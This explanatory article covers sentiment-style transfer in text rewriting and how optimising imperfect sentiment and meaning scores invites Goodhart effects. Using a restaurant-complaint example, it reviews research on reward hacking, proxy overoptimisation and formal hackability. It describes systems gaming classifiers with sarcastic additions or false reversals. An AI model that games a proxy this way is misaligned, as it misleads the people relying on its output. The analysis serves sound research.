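# Sentiment Scores and Meaning Preservation in Text Rewriting: How Optimising One Proxy Damages the Other

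## Rewriting a text for tone while keeping its meaning: the task and its scores

Text style transfer means rewriting a text to change one attribute, such as its formality, politeness or sentiment, while keeping the rest of its content the same. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, a survey of more than 100 articles by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), writes the task as p(x′ | a, x), the probability of a rewrite x′ given a source sentence x and an attribute a. Including x ties the output to particular content, which distinguishes style transfer from generating any text in a given style. Sentiment transfer usually turns a negative text positive or a positive one negative. It is the most popular task in the field, according to Jin and colleagues, although researchers dispute whether sentiment is a matter of style.

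Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced positive reframing in *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*. It is a closely related but stricter task, in which the rewrite must give a negative text a more hopeful tone without contradicting it. In their example, a sentiment transfer system can change one word of the review "this was a bland dish" and return "this was a tasty dish", which keeps the structure and topic but reverses the claim. Their reframe, "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one", still implies that the dish was disappointing. Crowdworkers wrote 8,349 such reframes of tweets tagged #stressed, using six strategies from positive psychology. One of these, neutralizing, turns "Wendy's customer service is terrible" into a remark that the service could use some improvement.

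Older programs for changing style used templates and tables of equivalent phrases. Neural networks entered the field with *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017), which trained one network to reduce a restaurant review to a style-free representation of its content and another to write that content out with the opposite sentiment. The system in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) deletes phrases that are far more common in negative reviews than in positive ones, finds a positive review that is similar apart from its positive phrases, and combines those phrases with the words left from the original. General language models then made such specialised systems optional. In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) gave a large model a few assorted example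 rewrites and an instruction in plain English, without training it for the requested style. Thirty writers who tried an editor built on this method made 333 requests, including for text "to be less diabolical" and "to be about mining".

Rewriting is now an everyday use of chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that writing is the main work-related use. According to a summary of the study by Harvard's D3, a research institute, writing accounts for 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those involve editing, critiquing or summarizing existing text.

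### One complaint, five rewrites

Take the sentence "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude." A system with the job of making it more positive might return any of these:

- (A) "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude."
- (B) "Great, the soup was cold and the waiter was rude."
- (C) "The soup was hot and the waiter was kind."
- (D) "I love this place!"
- (E) "The soup could have been warmer and the waiter seemed to be having a hard day."

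Which rewrites fail depends on the instruction. If the instruction is sentiment transfer, C is correct because it still discusses the soup's temperature and the waiter's manners but reverses the verdict on both. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar output, in which "great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers" is rewritten to describe "awesome staff" who are "very personable". The copy (A) fails because nothing has changed. B adds a cheerful word, but both complaints remain, and most readers would hear sarcasm. D is positive but no longer mentions the soup or the waiter. E also fails because it is still a complaint.

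Suppose the diner wants to send the restaurant a kinder version of the same complaint. C is then the most damaging of the five rewrites, because it is false and would lead the manager to think that nothing needs fixing. E is the best candidate because it comes close to the neutralizing strategy and contradicts nothing in the source. However, the waiter's hard day is a guess the diner never made, and E leaves the reader to infer the rudeness. Ziems and colleagues accept this kind of implication, but a stricter judge might not.

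Researchers also differ on which changes of meaning are acceptable. Reif and colleagues told their raters not to penalise changes that the requested transformation made necessary, and they note that some other evaluations forbid any information beyond what the input contains. The same rewrite could therefore pass in their study and fail in a stricter one.

### Why automatic scores stand in for readers

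Pairs of sentences with the same content and opposite sentiment hardly exist, so a rewriting model cannot easily learn from matched examples as translation systems do. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, observe that writers rarely produce such parallel texts and that commissioning them is expensive. Shen and colleagues therefore used star ratings from the business review site Yelp. They labelled every sentence positive if its review had more than three stars and negative if it had fewer than three, a rule they call an oversimplification because some sentences in any review are neutral. This gave them 350,000 positive and 250,000 negative sentences, all unpaired.

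With no correct answer to compare against, people can judge the output, but their ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and results from two studies are often not comparable. Training also requires scoring far more outputs than anyone could read. Researchers therefore use programs to score the outputs, commonly separate ones for sentiment, meaning and fluency.

The sentiment score comes from a classifier, a model trained on labelled reviews to estimate the probability that a text is positive. Many studies report the share of rewrites that the classifier assigns the intended sentiment. The classifier that Shen and colleagues used was right on 97.4% of their review sentences, but people wrote those sentences, and a system's rewrites may look different. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is only 80% accurate. A perfect rewriter will score about 80%, while a worse one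 that has learned the classifier's mistakes may score 90%. They warn against using the same classifier in training and evaluation, because the system can then "hack the metrics".

The most widely used score for meaning is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the short word sequences in the output also occur in a comparison text, which may be the source or a rewrite by a person. "The soup was" is one such sequence, and C shares it with the original complaint. A repeated word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the comparison text, so a system gains nothing by writing "soup" ten times. BLEU rewards copying, and Jin and colleagues report that returning the input unchanged earns about 40 points out of 100 on the Yelp data when the comparison texts are rewrites by people. Careful studies therefore include a copy baseline, a system that simply returns the source.

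Embedding similarity is the main alternative to counting words. A neural network turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space, and sentences with similar uses end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Embeddings can give credit for a paraphrase that shares few words with the source.

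Both kinds of meaning score penalise the changes a rewrite is supposed to make, which is a particular problem for sentiment. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) point this out for BLEU in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) extend the objection to embedding measures in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, because similarity to the source cannot distinguish a requested change from an error. For example, C loses points for "hot" and "kind" regardless of the instruction.

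Fluency is usually measured by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity summarises how unexpected the whole sentence was. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty at each word was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, although the measure favours common words, so "good" scores better than "agreeable" in the same sentence. Findings differ on how well perplexity tracks human ratings of fluency. It also does little to distinguish the five rewrites of the soup sentence, which are all decent English.

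### Rewards and Goodhart's law

Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the goal that people care about. The pressure on a proxy is greatest in reinforcement learning. There the model writes an output, a program converts the output into a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The method needs no example of a correct rewrite, which suits a task without paired sentences. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization*, for instance, trained models for positive reframing with one reward for positive sentiment and another for preserving content. In its simplest form such a combination is a weighted sum,

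R = w · S + (1 − w) · M,

where S is the sentiment score, M is the meaning score and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. Nothing else about the sentence enters the calculation. If a rewrite has a high R for a bad reason, training reinforces it all the same.

The general name for this hazard is Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a pattern seen in data tends to break down once people use it to control something. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts how Keith Hoskin reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

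This can happen in several ways, two of which are easy to see in restaurant reviews. First, a feature can correlate with quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long; optimising it then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, satisfied diners often write "great", so the word predicts satisfaction, but putting it in front of a complaint, as in B, does not make anyone more satisfied. Second, optimisation can push a system out of the range where the proxy was reliable, which *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart. A classifier trained on real reviews may be accurate on them but badly wrong about strings of praise that no diner would write.

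In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. For the diner with the complaint, B is roughly the useless case and C the harmful one.

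### Real trade-offs and gaming

Gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising a proxy without improving the goal it stands for, or while harming that goal. If training happens to favour outputs like B, a system can game a score without intending to. Pauli and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues (2020) showing that even a trivial system that attaches style words to the source sentence can game the usual evaluation.

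A real trade-off is a conflict between goals that would remain even with perfect measurement. If we replaced both scores with a reader who knows exactly what the diner wants, B would lose its advantage, and so would C if the diner wanted an honest complaint. The reader would still have to choose between A and E, because E is gentler but conveys less about how the waiter behaved. Softening the text further would remove more information, so even this reader could only decide how much information to give up for a gentler tone.

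Gaming and a real trade-off look alike in a table of results, because in both cases the sentiment score goes up and the meaning score goes down. They call for different responses, since a better measure can remove only the gaming. The scores can also conflict when the goals do not. If the instruction is to flip the sentiment, C gets a lower similarity score for following it.

In the founding experiments, a higher sentiment score did not mean more successful rewrites. Shen and colleagues compared their system with one by Hu and colleagues (2017), which was trained directly with a sentiment classifier. Hu's system had the higher sentiment score, 83.5% to 78.4%, and human judges agreed that its sentences more often had the right sentiment. But when judges also saw the source sentence, they rated its rewrites successful 41.0% of the time, against 41.5% for Shen's system. Given "my goodness it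 was so gross", Hu's system returned a sentence about a husband's phenomenal steak, a failure similar to D.

Evidence for a real trade-off has to come from human ratings, because a flawed scoring program can produce an apparent trade-off by itself. Pauli and colleagues correlated people's ratings of style change with their ratings of content preservation across several existing datasets. The correlation was positive for formality (0.387) and for one set of simplified texts (0.709), but negative for sentiment (−0.342). This is consistent with a real trade-off specific to sentiment, but the ratings cover only the outputs of particular systems, and better rewrites might have existed.

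Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers to flip the sentiment of the Yelp test sentences while preserving the content, and raters gave the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for both sentiment and content. The best automatic system got 4.0 for sentiment and 3.7 for content. Most of the conflict between the two goals in the automatic outputs therefore came from the systems, at least under an instruction that permits C. People found Amazon product reviews harder, and their rewrites got 3.7 for sentiment and 4.0 for content.

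Positive reframing rules out C, and the trade-off between positivity and meaning may be harder to avoid there. In the human ratings that Ziems and colleagues collected, GPT-3, working from a few examples, scored 4.17 for positivity and 3.73 for meaning. BART, a smaller model trained on the reframed pairs, scored 3.81 and 4.13. The two models differ in too many ways for these scores to show whether the task itself forces the trade-off.

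## Conceptual arguments: whether sentiment can change while meaning stays

Whether the task forces a trade-off between positivity and meaning depends on what counts as meaning. Some researchers hold that the sentiment of a sentence is part of its meaning, so no rewrite can reverse the sentiment and keep the meaning. Others treat sentiment as style because it is what differs between sets of negative and positive reviews, and they ask a system to preserve everything else. Positive reframing changes the task by requiring that a rewrite not contradict its source.

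### Sentiment as part of the meaning

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, argue that if style transfer must preserve meaning, every successful output must be a paraphrase of its input. They allow paraphrases to differ slightly in meaning, and they define style as the patterns of word choice and sentence structure that can vary among such paraphrases. "This was a tasty dish" is not a paraphrase of "this was a bland dish", even by this standard. They therefore call sentiment transfer a different task, attribute transfer, and leave sentiment data out of their experiments.

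Their motive is largely practical, since text simplification, writing assistance and disguising an author's identity are useful only if the meaning survives. They acknowledge that not everyone accepts a division between style and meaning, citing the linguist Penelope Eckert as someone who considers the two inseparable.

For styles other than sentiment, their results suggest the division works fairly well. They trained a model to paraphrase sentences written in 11 styles, including Shakespeare, the Bible and tweets. A classifier recognised the style of 88.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of the paraphrases, so rewording had removed much of the style. A second model rewrote each paraphrase in the target style. When they used this method to change how formal a text was, raters accepted 76% of the outputs as paraphrases, compared with under 25% for two earlier systems that changed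 the style about as often. Most of the earlier systems' damage to meaning was therefore avoidable. The same method would not turn a complaint into praise, because a faithful paraphrase of "the soup was cold" is still a complaint.

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, had already argued that treating sentiment as a style leads to a contradiction. Most people would say that "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy" have the same style but different meanings. Suppose sentiment is a style anyway, and we score a system on the sum of its accuracy on meaning and its accuracy on style. If the two accuracies depend on each other, it makes no sense to talk about transferring the style alone. If they are independent, "this place has candy" must carry all the meaning and "great" all the style. "This place has cotton candy" would then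 have the same content as the original and a neutral sentiment. As a negative rewrite, it might score better than "that fella sells awful caramels", even though only the latter criticises the sweets.

The cotton candy example is weaker than the rest of the argument, since a better measure of content could tell cotton candy from candy in general. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov's more durable contribution is the test that style should be "orthogonal" to meaning, so that a writer can express any relevant information in any style. Formality passes because a diner can report a waiter's rudeness in formal or casual English. Sentiment fails if a positive style means one that readers take as praise, because the diner can't turn the complaint into praise without changing what it reports. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov consider the task useful in industry, but they would call it sentiment transfer and drop the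 word "style".

Troiano and colleagues agree with them. They put sentiment among the styles that are "on the fence" between style and content, and say they call it a style for convenience. They also describe a compromise attempted by Prabhumoye and colleagues (2018), who asked systems to preserve a text's intent, such as making a criticism, but to preserve its content less strictly. This only helps if we know how broadly to describe the intent. C, which says the soup was hot and the waiter kind, preserves the diner's intent if we describe it as reviewing the restaurant, but not if we describe it as complaining.

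### Sentiment as whatever differs between two sets of texts

Most systems use a looser definition, which Jin and colleagues call data-driven. It treats whatever stays the same across two collections of text, such as negative and positive reviews, as content and whatever varies as style. Jin and colleagues adopt this definition because neural networks need large labelled datasets for training. They concede that a positive or negative opinion is "more of a content-related attribute", and they list sentiment with topic and political slant under content preferences, separately from formality and politeness. Another review, *Text Style Transfer* (2020), also calls the status of sentiment arguable, while noting that most existing methods can run on any dataset with suitable labels.

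The data-driven definition is thus an engineering convention, and someone can accept it and still agree with Krishna and colleagues that C does not mean what the diner wrote. The two sides disagree mainly about what task a system should be given.

One weakness of the convention is that two collections may differ in ways unrelated to sentiment. Jin and colleagues report that a classifier's sentiment ratings of Amazon product reviews had almost no correlation with human ratings, because some kinds of product attract mostly positive or mostly negative reviews. Taken literally, the definition would make the kind of product part of the style, so a system could make a review more "positive" by changing the product it describes to a better-liked one.

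If we set that problem aside, some of the apparent conflict between sentiment and meaning under the definition comes from how similarity is measured. In *Balancing the Style-Content Trade-Off in Sentiment Transfer Using Polarity-Aware Denoising*, Mukherjee, Kasner and Dušek (2023) ask a system to keep only the "sentiment-independent" content, so "The food was delicious" is a correct rewrite of "The food was tasteless". Mukherjee et al. also computed similarity after masking the positive and negative words in both sentences, because ordinary similarity scores penalise that change.

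Their results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. One baseline, which translated each sentence into German and back without trying to alter its tone, changed the sentiment of 0.4% of sentences and had an average similarity to the source of 0.828. Another, a pair of models that each learned to write in one sentiment, changed 89.3% and had a similarity of 0.394. With the sentiment words masked, the similarities were 0.768 and 0.611, so the gap between the baselines shrank from 0.43 to 0.16. Masking therefore removed more than half of the apparent loss of content, but it also alters how the similarity measure behaves, as the lower score for the German round trip shows.

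The rest of the gap needs another explanation. Among the improved versions that Mukherjee and colleagues built, those that changed the sentiment more often tended to preserve less meaning, even as measured by masked similarity. One version changed the sentiment of 58.7% of sentences with a masked similarity of 0.727, and another changed 85.2% with 0.646.

### Positive reframing: a rewrite that may not contradict its source

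Ziems and colleagues forbade contradictions on psychological grounds, citing research suggesting that fake positivity can do more harm than good. Their strategies target cognitive distortions, which are exaggerated or irrational thoughts such as taking one failure as proof of a permanent flaw.

Besides neutralizing, they used five strategies:

- Growth mindset presents a flaw as something the writer can work on. "I'm such a lazy procrastinator" becomes "I'm determined to learn better time management."
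- Impermanence treats a setback as temporary or common. A student who failed a test and concludes that they must be too stupid for school writes instead that "everyone slips up now and then".
- Optimism shifts the emphasis to the good side of the situation, such as the weekend that follows an exhausting week.
- Self-affirmation draws on the writer's strengths or values, as in the remark about having made tastier dishes.
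- Thankfulness finds something to be grateful for. Someone who dislikes being at home and hopes to be called in to work early becomes someone who is thankful for their job.

After passing a qualification test, 204 crowdworkers wrote reframes, with two people working independently on each tweet. Workers could combine strategies, and optimism appeared in 48.7% of the reframes, neutralizing in 36.1%, and self-affirmation, the rarest, in 10.1%. Other annotators rated how likely someone in the original situation would be to say something similar, and the average ratings ranged from 3.53 out of 5 for neutralizing to 4.03 for impermanence.

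These examples show that avoiding contradiction is a weaker requirement than preserving meaning. The thankful worker's reframe is consistent with being unhappy at home, but a reader would not learn of the unhappiness from it. Raters noticed such losses, and gave the human reframes 3.80 out of 5 for preserving meaning. The best model, a version of BART that received the intended strategy along with the tweet, scored 4.23. This does not necessarily mean that the model was better at reframing, because small changes are a safe way to preserve meaning. When Ziems and colleagues read 100 of its outputs, 26% had made only insubstantial changes, such as "I don't like it" for "I hate it". The rating scale was also lenient, since reframes picked at random from the training data scored 2.79.

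Another 9% of the outputs contradicted the source. In one, "this math class is impossible to pass" became "This math class is hard, but I know I can pass it". Ziems and colleagues count this as a failure, which seems right if the student meant the sentence literally. If the student was exaggerating out of stress, the rewrite does much the same thing as the reframe that dropped "too stupid for school". To tell a contradiction from a corrected exaggeration, a reader has to judge what the writer believes, and the text alone may not show that.

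More recent work keeps the rule against denial but specifies more precisely what may change. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) describes attributional reframing, which keeps a negative event but changes the explanation for it. It replaces an internal, permanent and general cause ("I'm bad at everything") with an external, temporary and specific one ("that exam was unusually hard"). Many rewrites of the same text can be acceptable, so evaluation needs human judgement or purpose-built measures.

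### What the probing study found

The arguments so far concern what words mean. In *Style versus Content*, Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020) examined whether neural networks separate sentiment from content in practice. They trained five related systems on Yelp reviews, starting from the two-network design of Shen and colleagues, in which an encoder turns a sentence into a vector and a generator writes a new sentence from it. One variant used a general-purpose encoder trained by other researchers. Another had a separate generator for each sentiment. The remaining two gave the generator the vector again at every word, to help it retain the content.

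They then probed each system by training a small classifier to predict the sentiment of the source sentence from the vector alone. If the encoder had removed all trace of sentiment, the classifier would have been right about half the time, because the data were balanced. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 91.85% to 99.97%.

| System | Source sentiment recovered from the vector | Rewrites with the requested sentiment | Content similarity |
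|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | 99.97% | 78.8% | 0.925 |
| General-purpose encoder | 93.84% | 39.3% | 0.895 |
| Two generators | 97.56% | 94.4% | 0.910 |
| Base system, content repeated | 98.39% | 66.0% | 0.930 |
| Two generators, content repeated | 91.85% | 90.7% | 0.860 |

The similarity figures leave out sentiment words. They cover a narrower range than they seem to, because comparing the rewrites with random sentences of the same sentiment already gave 0.817. Using two generators raised the sentiment score but lowered the content score within that range. In a human check of 150 source sentences and their rewrites by the base and two-generator systems, participants also found that the two-generator system achieved the requested sentiment more often (67.6% against 58.3%) but preserved the content less often (41.6% against 52.2%).

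Jafaritazehjani and colleagues conclude that these systems cannot usefully separate style from content, at least when sentiment is treated as a style. They suggest that encoders discard content by mistake when they try to discard sentiment. The table supports this only in part. Repeating the content lowered the recoverable sentiment in both systems. Content similarity also fell in the two-generator system, as they would expect, but it rose slightly in the base system.

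### A fact about language or a limit of the models?

A high probe score does not show that separation is impossible, because the training objectives evaluated the output sentences and did not directly penalise an encoder for keeping the source sentiment. Jafaritazehjani and colleagues themselves suggest that keeping it helps a system with a single generator determine whether to reproduce the sentence or reverse its sentiment.

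However, some of the result probably reflects language itself. A vector that accurately records "the soup was cold" also reveals that the diner was unhappy, even though the sentence contains no word for unhappiness. An encoder would have to drop the soup's temperature to remove the sentiment completely. By the standard of Krishna and colleagues, then, a probe should predict sentiment well from a good encoder's vectors whenever the facts in a sentence imply it.

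Later researchers have not settled the matter. According to Troiano and colleagues, *Decomposing Textual Information For Style Transfer* (2019) took the more hopeful view that, depending on a network's design, its internal representations might separate style from content even where individual words do not. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a theoretical result that such separation is impossible without built-in assumptions or some form of supervision. When they used a sentiment dictionary as supervision, the trade-off shrank but remained. The difficulty extends beyond sentiment, as Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues, in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), call the automatic separation of an author's style from content a "longstanding and possibly insurmountable problem".

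Large language models can rewrite a text without an explicit step that separates sentiment from meaning, so their output is a better guide to what is possible than that of the old encoders. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) checked 84 language-model rewrites of feedback on translations. The rewrites kept the original criticism in 81 cases, but only 70 passed a strict test of preservation. When the model failed while making feedback more negative, it more often made a mixed or largely positive assessment sound harsh overall, and rarely invented an unrelated criticism. The subject of a criticism thus seems fairly easy to preserve when the tone changes, but its severity is harder to preserve because it is arguably part of both the tone and the meaning.

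News writing leaves more room to vary the tone, because many of the facts do not depend on the writer's opinion. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, made 540 variants of 60 news articles by changing features such as the evaluative wording while keeping the individual facts. Liu then asked three families of models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, to undo the changes. The models preserved about 84% of the facts but reversed only 4% to 7% of the changes, and did hardly better when they had correctly recognised the slant. This failure was a limit of the models, because a version with the same facts and the original framing existed in every case. A sentence such as "The waiter was rude" leaves less room to vary the tone, because most of its content is the evaluation.

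### What the definitions imply for C and E

If a rewrite has to be a paraphrase, turning a complaint into praise necessarily sets sentiment against meaning. C fails as a paraphrase, and a more accurate measure of meaning would only make that clearer. E, in which the soup could have been warmer and the waiter seemed to be having a hard day, is borderline because only its first half is close to a paraphrase. "The soup was not hot and the waiter was impolite" would be a safer paraphrase, but it is barely more positive than the original.

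Under the data-driven definition, C succeeds and E fails, so an accurate sentiment classifier would correctly give E a lower score. The drop in C's similarity score is a measurement error. Masking the sentiment words could correct it, provided the list of these words includes "cold", which is negative for soup but positive for beer.

Positive reframing excludes C, however high its sentiment score. E is acceptable in principle. A score based on shared words would underrate it, because "could have been warmer" implies that the soup was too cold without using the word "cold". A score that accounted for implications would correct this, but it should still deduct something because E omits the waiter's rudeness.

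## Theory: what happens when two imperfect scores are optimised together

Suppose again that the diner wants to send the restaurant a kinder version of the same complaint, which makes E the best of the five rewrites. The table gives each rewrite an invented sentiment score and meaning score, chosen to resemble those from a classifier that responds to words such as "great" and a similarity measure that counts shared words. C gets a higher meaning score than E because it changes only two words of the original.

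| Rewrite | Sentiment | Meaning | Average | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the complaint, unchanged | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.510 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| B: "Great, the soup was cold…" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.855 | 0.924 |
| C: hot soup, kind waiter | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.885 | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| D: "I love this place!" | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.595 | 0.198 | 0.333 |
| E: "The soup could have been warmer…" | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.338 | 0.563 |

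The average is the weighted sum R = w · S + (1 − w) · M with w = 0.5. Each rewrite's reward is linear in w. A's reward is 1 − 0.98w and B's is 0.95 − 0.05w, so B overtakes A at w = 0.05/0.93, or about 0.05. E does not have the highest reward at any weight. As the developer puts more weight on sentiment, the highest reward moves from A, the unaltered complaint, to B, the sarcastic one, then to C, the false one, at about 0.68, and finally to D, which mentions neither the soup nor the waiter, at about 0.97.

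Changing the formula does not help E either. B scores higher than E on both measures, so any reward that rises with each score is higher for B than for E. The product and the harmonic mean give a low reward to a rewrite that does badly on one measure, which hurts A and D, but B still gets the highest reward under both formulas. Setting a minimum for each score also fails, because B meets any pair of minimums that E meets.

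A, B, C and D form the frontier, since none of the five rewrites beats any of them on both scores. The choice of formula affects which point on the frontier wins. A sixth rewrite with scores of 0.93 and 0.86 would lie on the frontier but never win a weighted sum, because B scores higher at weights below 0.75 and C scores higher at weights above 0.6. A rule that picks the highest sentiment score among rewrites with a meaning score of at least 0.85 would select the sixth rewrite. No such rule can select E, which lies behind the frontier.

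The problem therefore comes from the scores, not the weights. For this diner, B's sentiment score is far too high because readers would hear sarcasm, and C's meaning score is far too high because C reverses both complaints. Correcting only one is not enough. If a better classifier gave B a sentiment score of 0.05, C would still beat E on both measures. If a better meaning score gave C and D 0.05 for contradicting the diner, B would still beat E. With both corrections, A wins for w below about 0.37, E wins up to about 0.56, and D wins above that. The weight then controls the trade-off between tone and information, as a developer would expect.

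### Why safe proxies are rare

The soup example might just be a case of badly chosen scores. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when any imperfect reward is safe to optimise. Their definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing outputs. For a system that rewrites one sentence, a policy is a set of probabilities, one for each possible rewrite, and its value J is the average reward it earns. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

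J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is true quality, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score but lowers true quality. With an unhackable proxy, no such switch exists.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always or never cleans a given room. If the robot can also act at random, this proxy becomes hackable too, because it ranks cleaning the attic half the time above cleaning the kitchen every time, while the owner would prefer the kitchen.

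Language models choose their words at random, with probabilities that training adjusts. For such cases, the main theorem shows that if the available policies include every small adjustment around some starting point, two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all the policies identically. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

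A proxy can fail this test even if it ranks every rewrite correctly. Suppose the true quality of E, A and C is 1, 0.5 and 0, while a proxy gives them 1, 0.9 and 0. A system that returns E 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both true quality and the proxy. A system that always returns A has a quality of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0.9, so training on the proxy would favour the worse system. The proxy would have to equal true quality, up to a change of scale and an added constant, to be safe for every mixture of rewrites. A weighted sum of a sentiment classifier and a similarity score almost certainly won't meet that standard.

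The theorem also covers policies that already score well, so considering only those does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues found an exception for finite sets of policies, where a safe and non-trivial proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this result, which is that the policies' patterns of behaviour must not all lie on one line. If every available policy mixes the same two rewrites, for example, any proxy that isn't constant ranks the policies either exactly as true quality does or in the reverse order. The exception helps little in practice, because a safe proxy may exist without anyone knowing how to build it, and the soup scores fail even on a fixed list of five rewrites.

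However, the definition is very strict. It counts even reversals that are tiny or that training would be unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should also separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxies of varying accuracy in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward fell at some point as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for rewriting systems, but it shows that a hackable proxy often does no visible harm.

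Karwowski and colleagues also explain the drop geometrically. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the policies that never act at random. Optimisation moves the system towards the corner that the proxy favours. If the angle between the proxy and true reward is small, both favour the same corner, but beyond a critical angle the system ends up at a different one. In the soup example, the corners are the five rewrites. Changing w changes the proxy's direction, and the favoured corner switches when w is 0.05, 0.68 and 0.97.

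### Goals that the proxy leaves out

Hackability means only that harmful changes are possible, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimisation is certain to make them. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes share a limited resource, so once it is fully used, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

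Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the score, so the optimisation could not yet have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommendation system that should serve advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair. A second theorem describes when the eventual loss exceeds any given limit. Roughly, extreme changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and an attribute missing from the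 proxy must be able to fall far enough.

As the first theorem predicts, rewarding sentiment alone (w = 1) selects D, which has the lowest meaning score of the five. Adding a meaning score to the proxy covers one missing goal but still omits others, such as whether the diner sounds sincere and whether the manager learns what to fix. B does badly on sincerity, and C does badly on telling the manager what to fix.

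The theorem applies fully to rewriting only if tone and content compete for a resource. Under a strict length limit they compete for words, because a cheerful phrase takes the place of a detail. Without a limit, words are not scarce, and B keeps every word of the complaint and adds one. The crowdworkers hired by Li and colleagues also had little trouble meeting both goals when they flipped the sentiment of restaurant reviews.

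The scarce resource is the choice of word at each point in a sentence. A sentence can call the waiter "rude", "kind" or something in between, and this choice determines both how pleasant the sentence sounds and what the manager learns about the waiter. The assumption of a shared resource therefore seems roughly right for evaluative words if the diner wants to stay honest. It seems wrong for neutral facts such as the date of the visit, which a rewrite can keep without sounding less pleasant. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem about unlimited losses does not apply, because a rewrite can lose at most all of the original content.

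Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold the attributes missing from the proxy fixed while the robot optimises the rest. A rewriting system could do this by leaving the facts unchanged and editing only the tone, although "cold" in the soup sentence conveys both fact and tone. The second is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. They prove that this leads to steady improvement if the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing, and if the current proxy always covers the attributes that matter most per unit of resource. A writer who reads each draft and revises the instructions does something similar.

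### How quality rises and then falls

Optimising a flawed proxy usually helps at first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how long the benefit lasts. The researchers, at OpenAI, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised answers against a proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

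They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the system with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after optimisation. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score approximately followed

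- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces quality. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers chose the curve's form using experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

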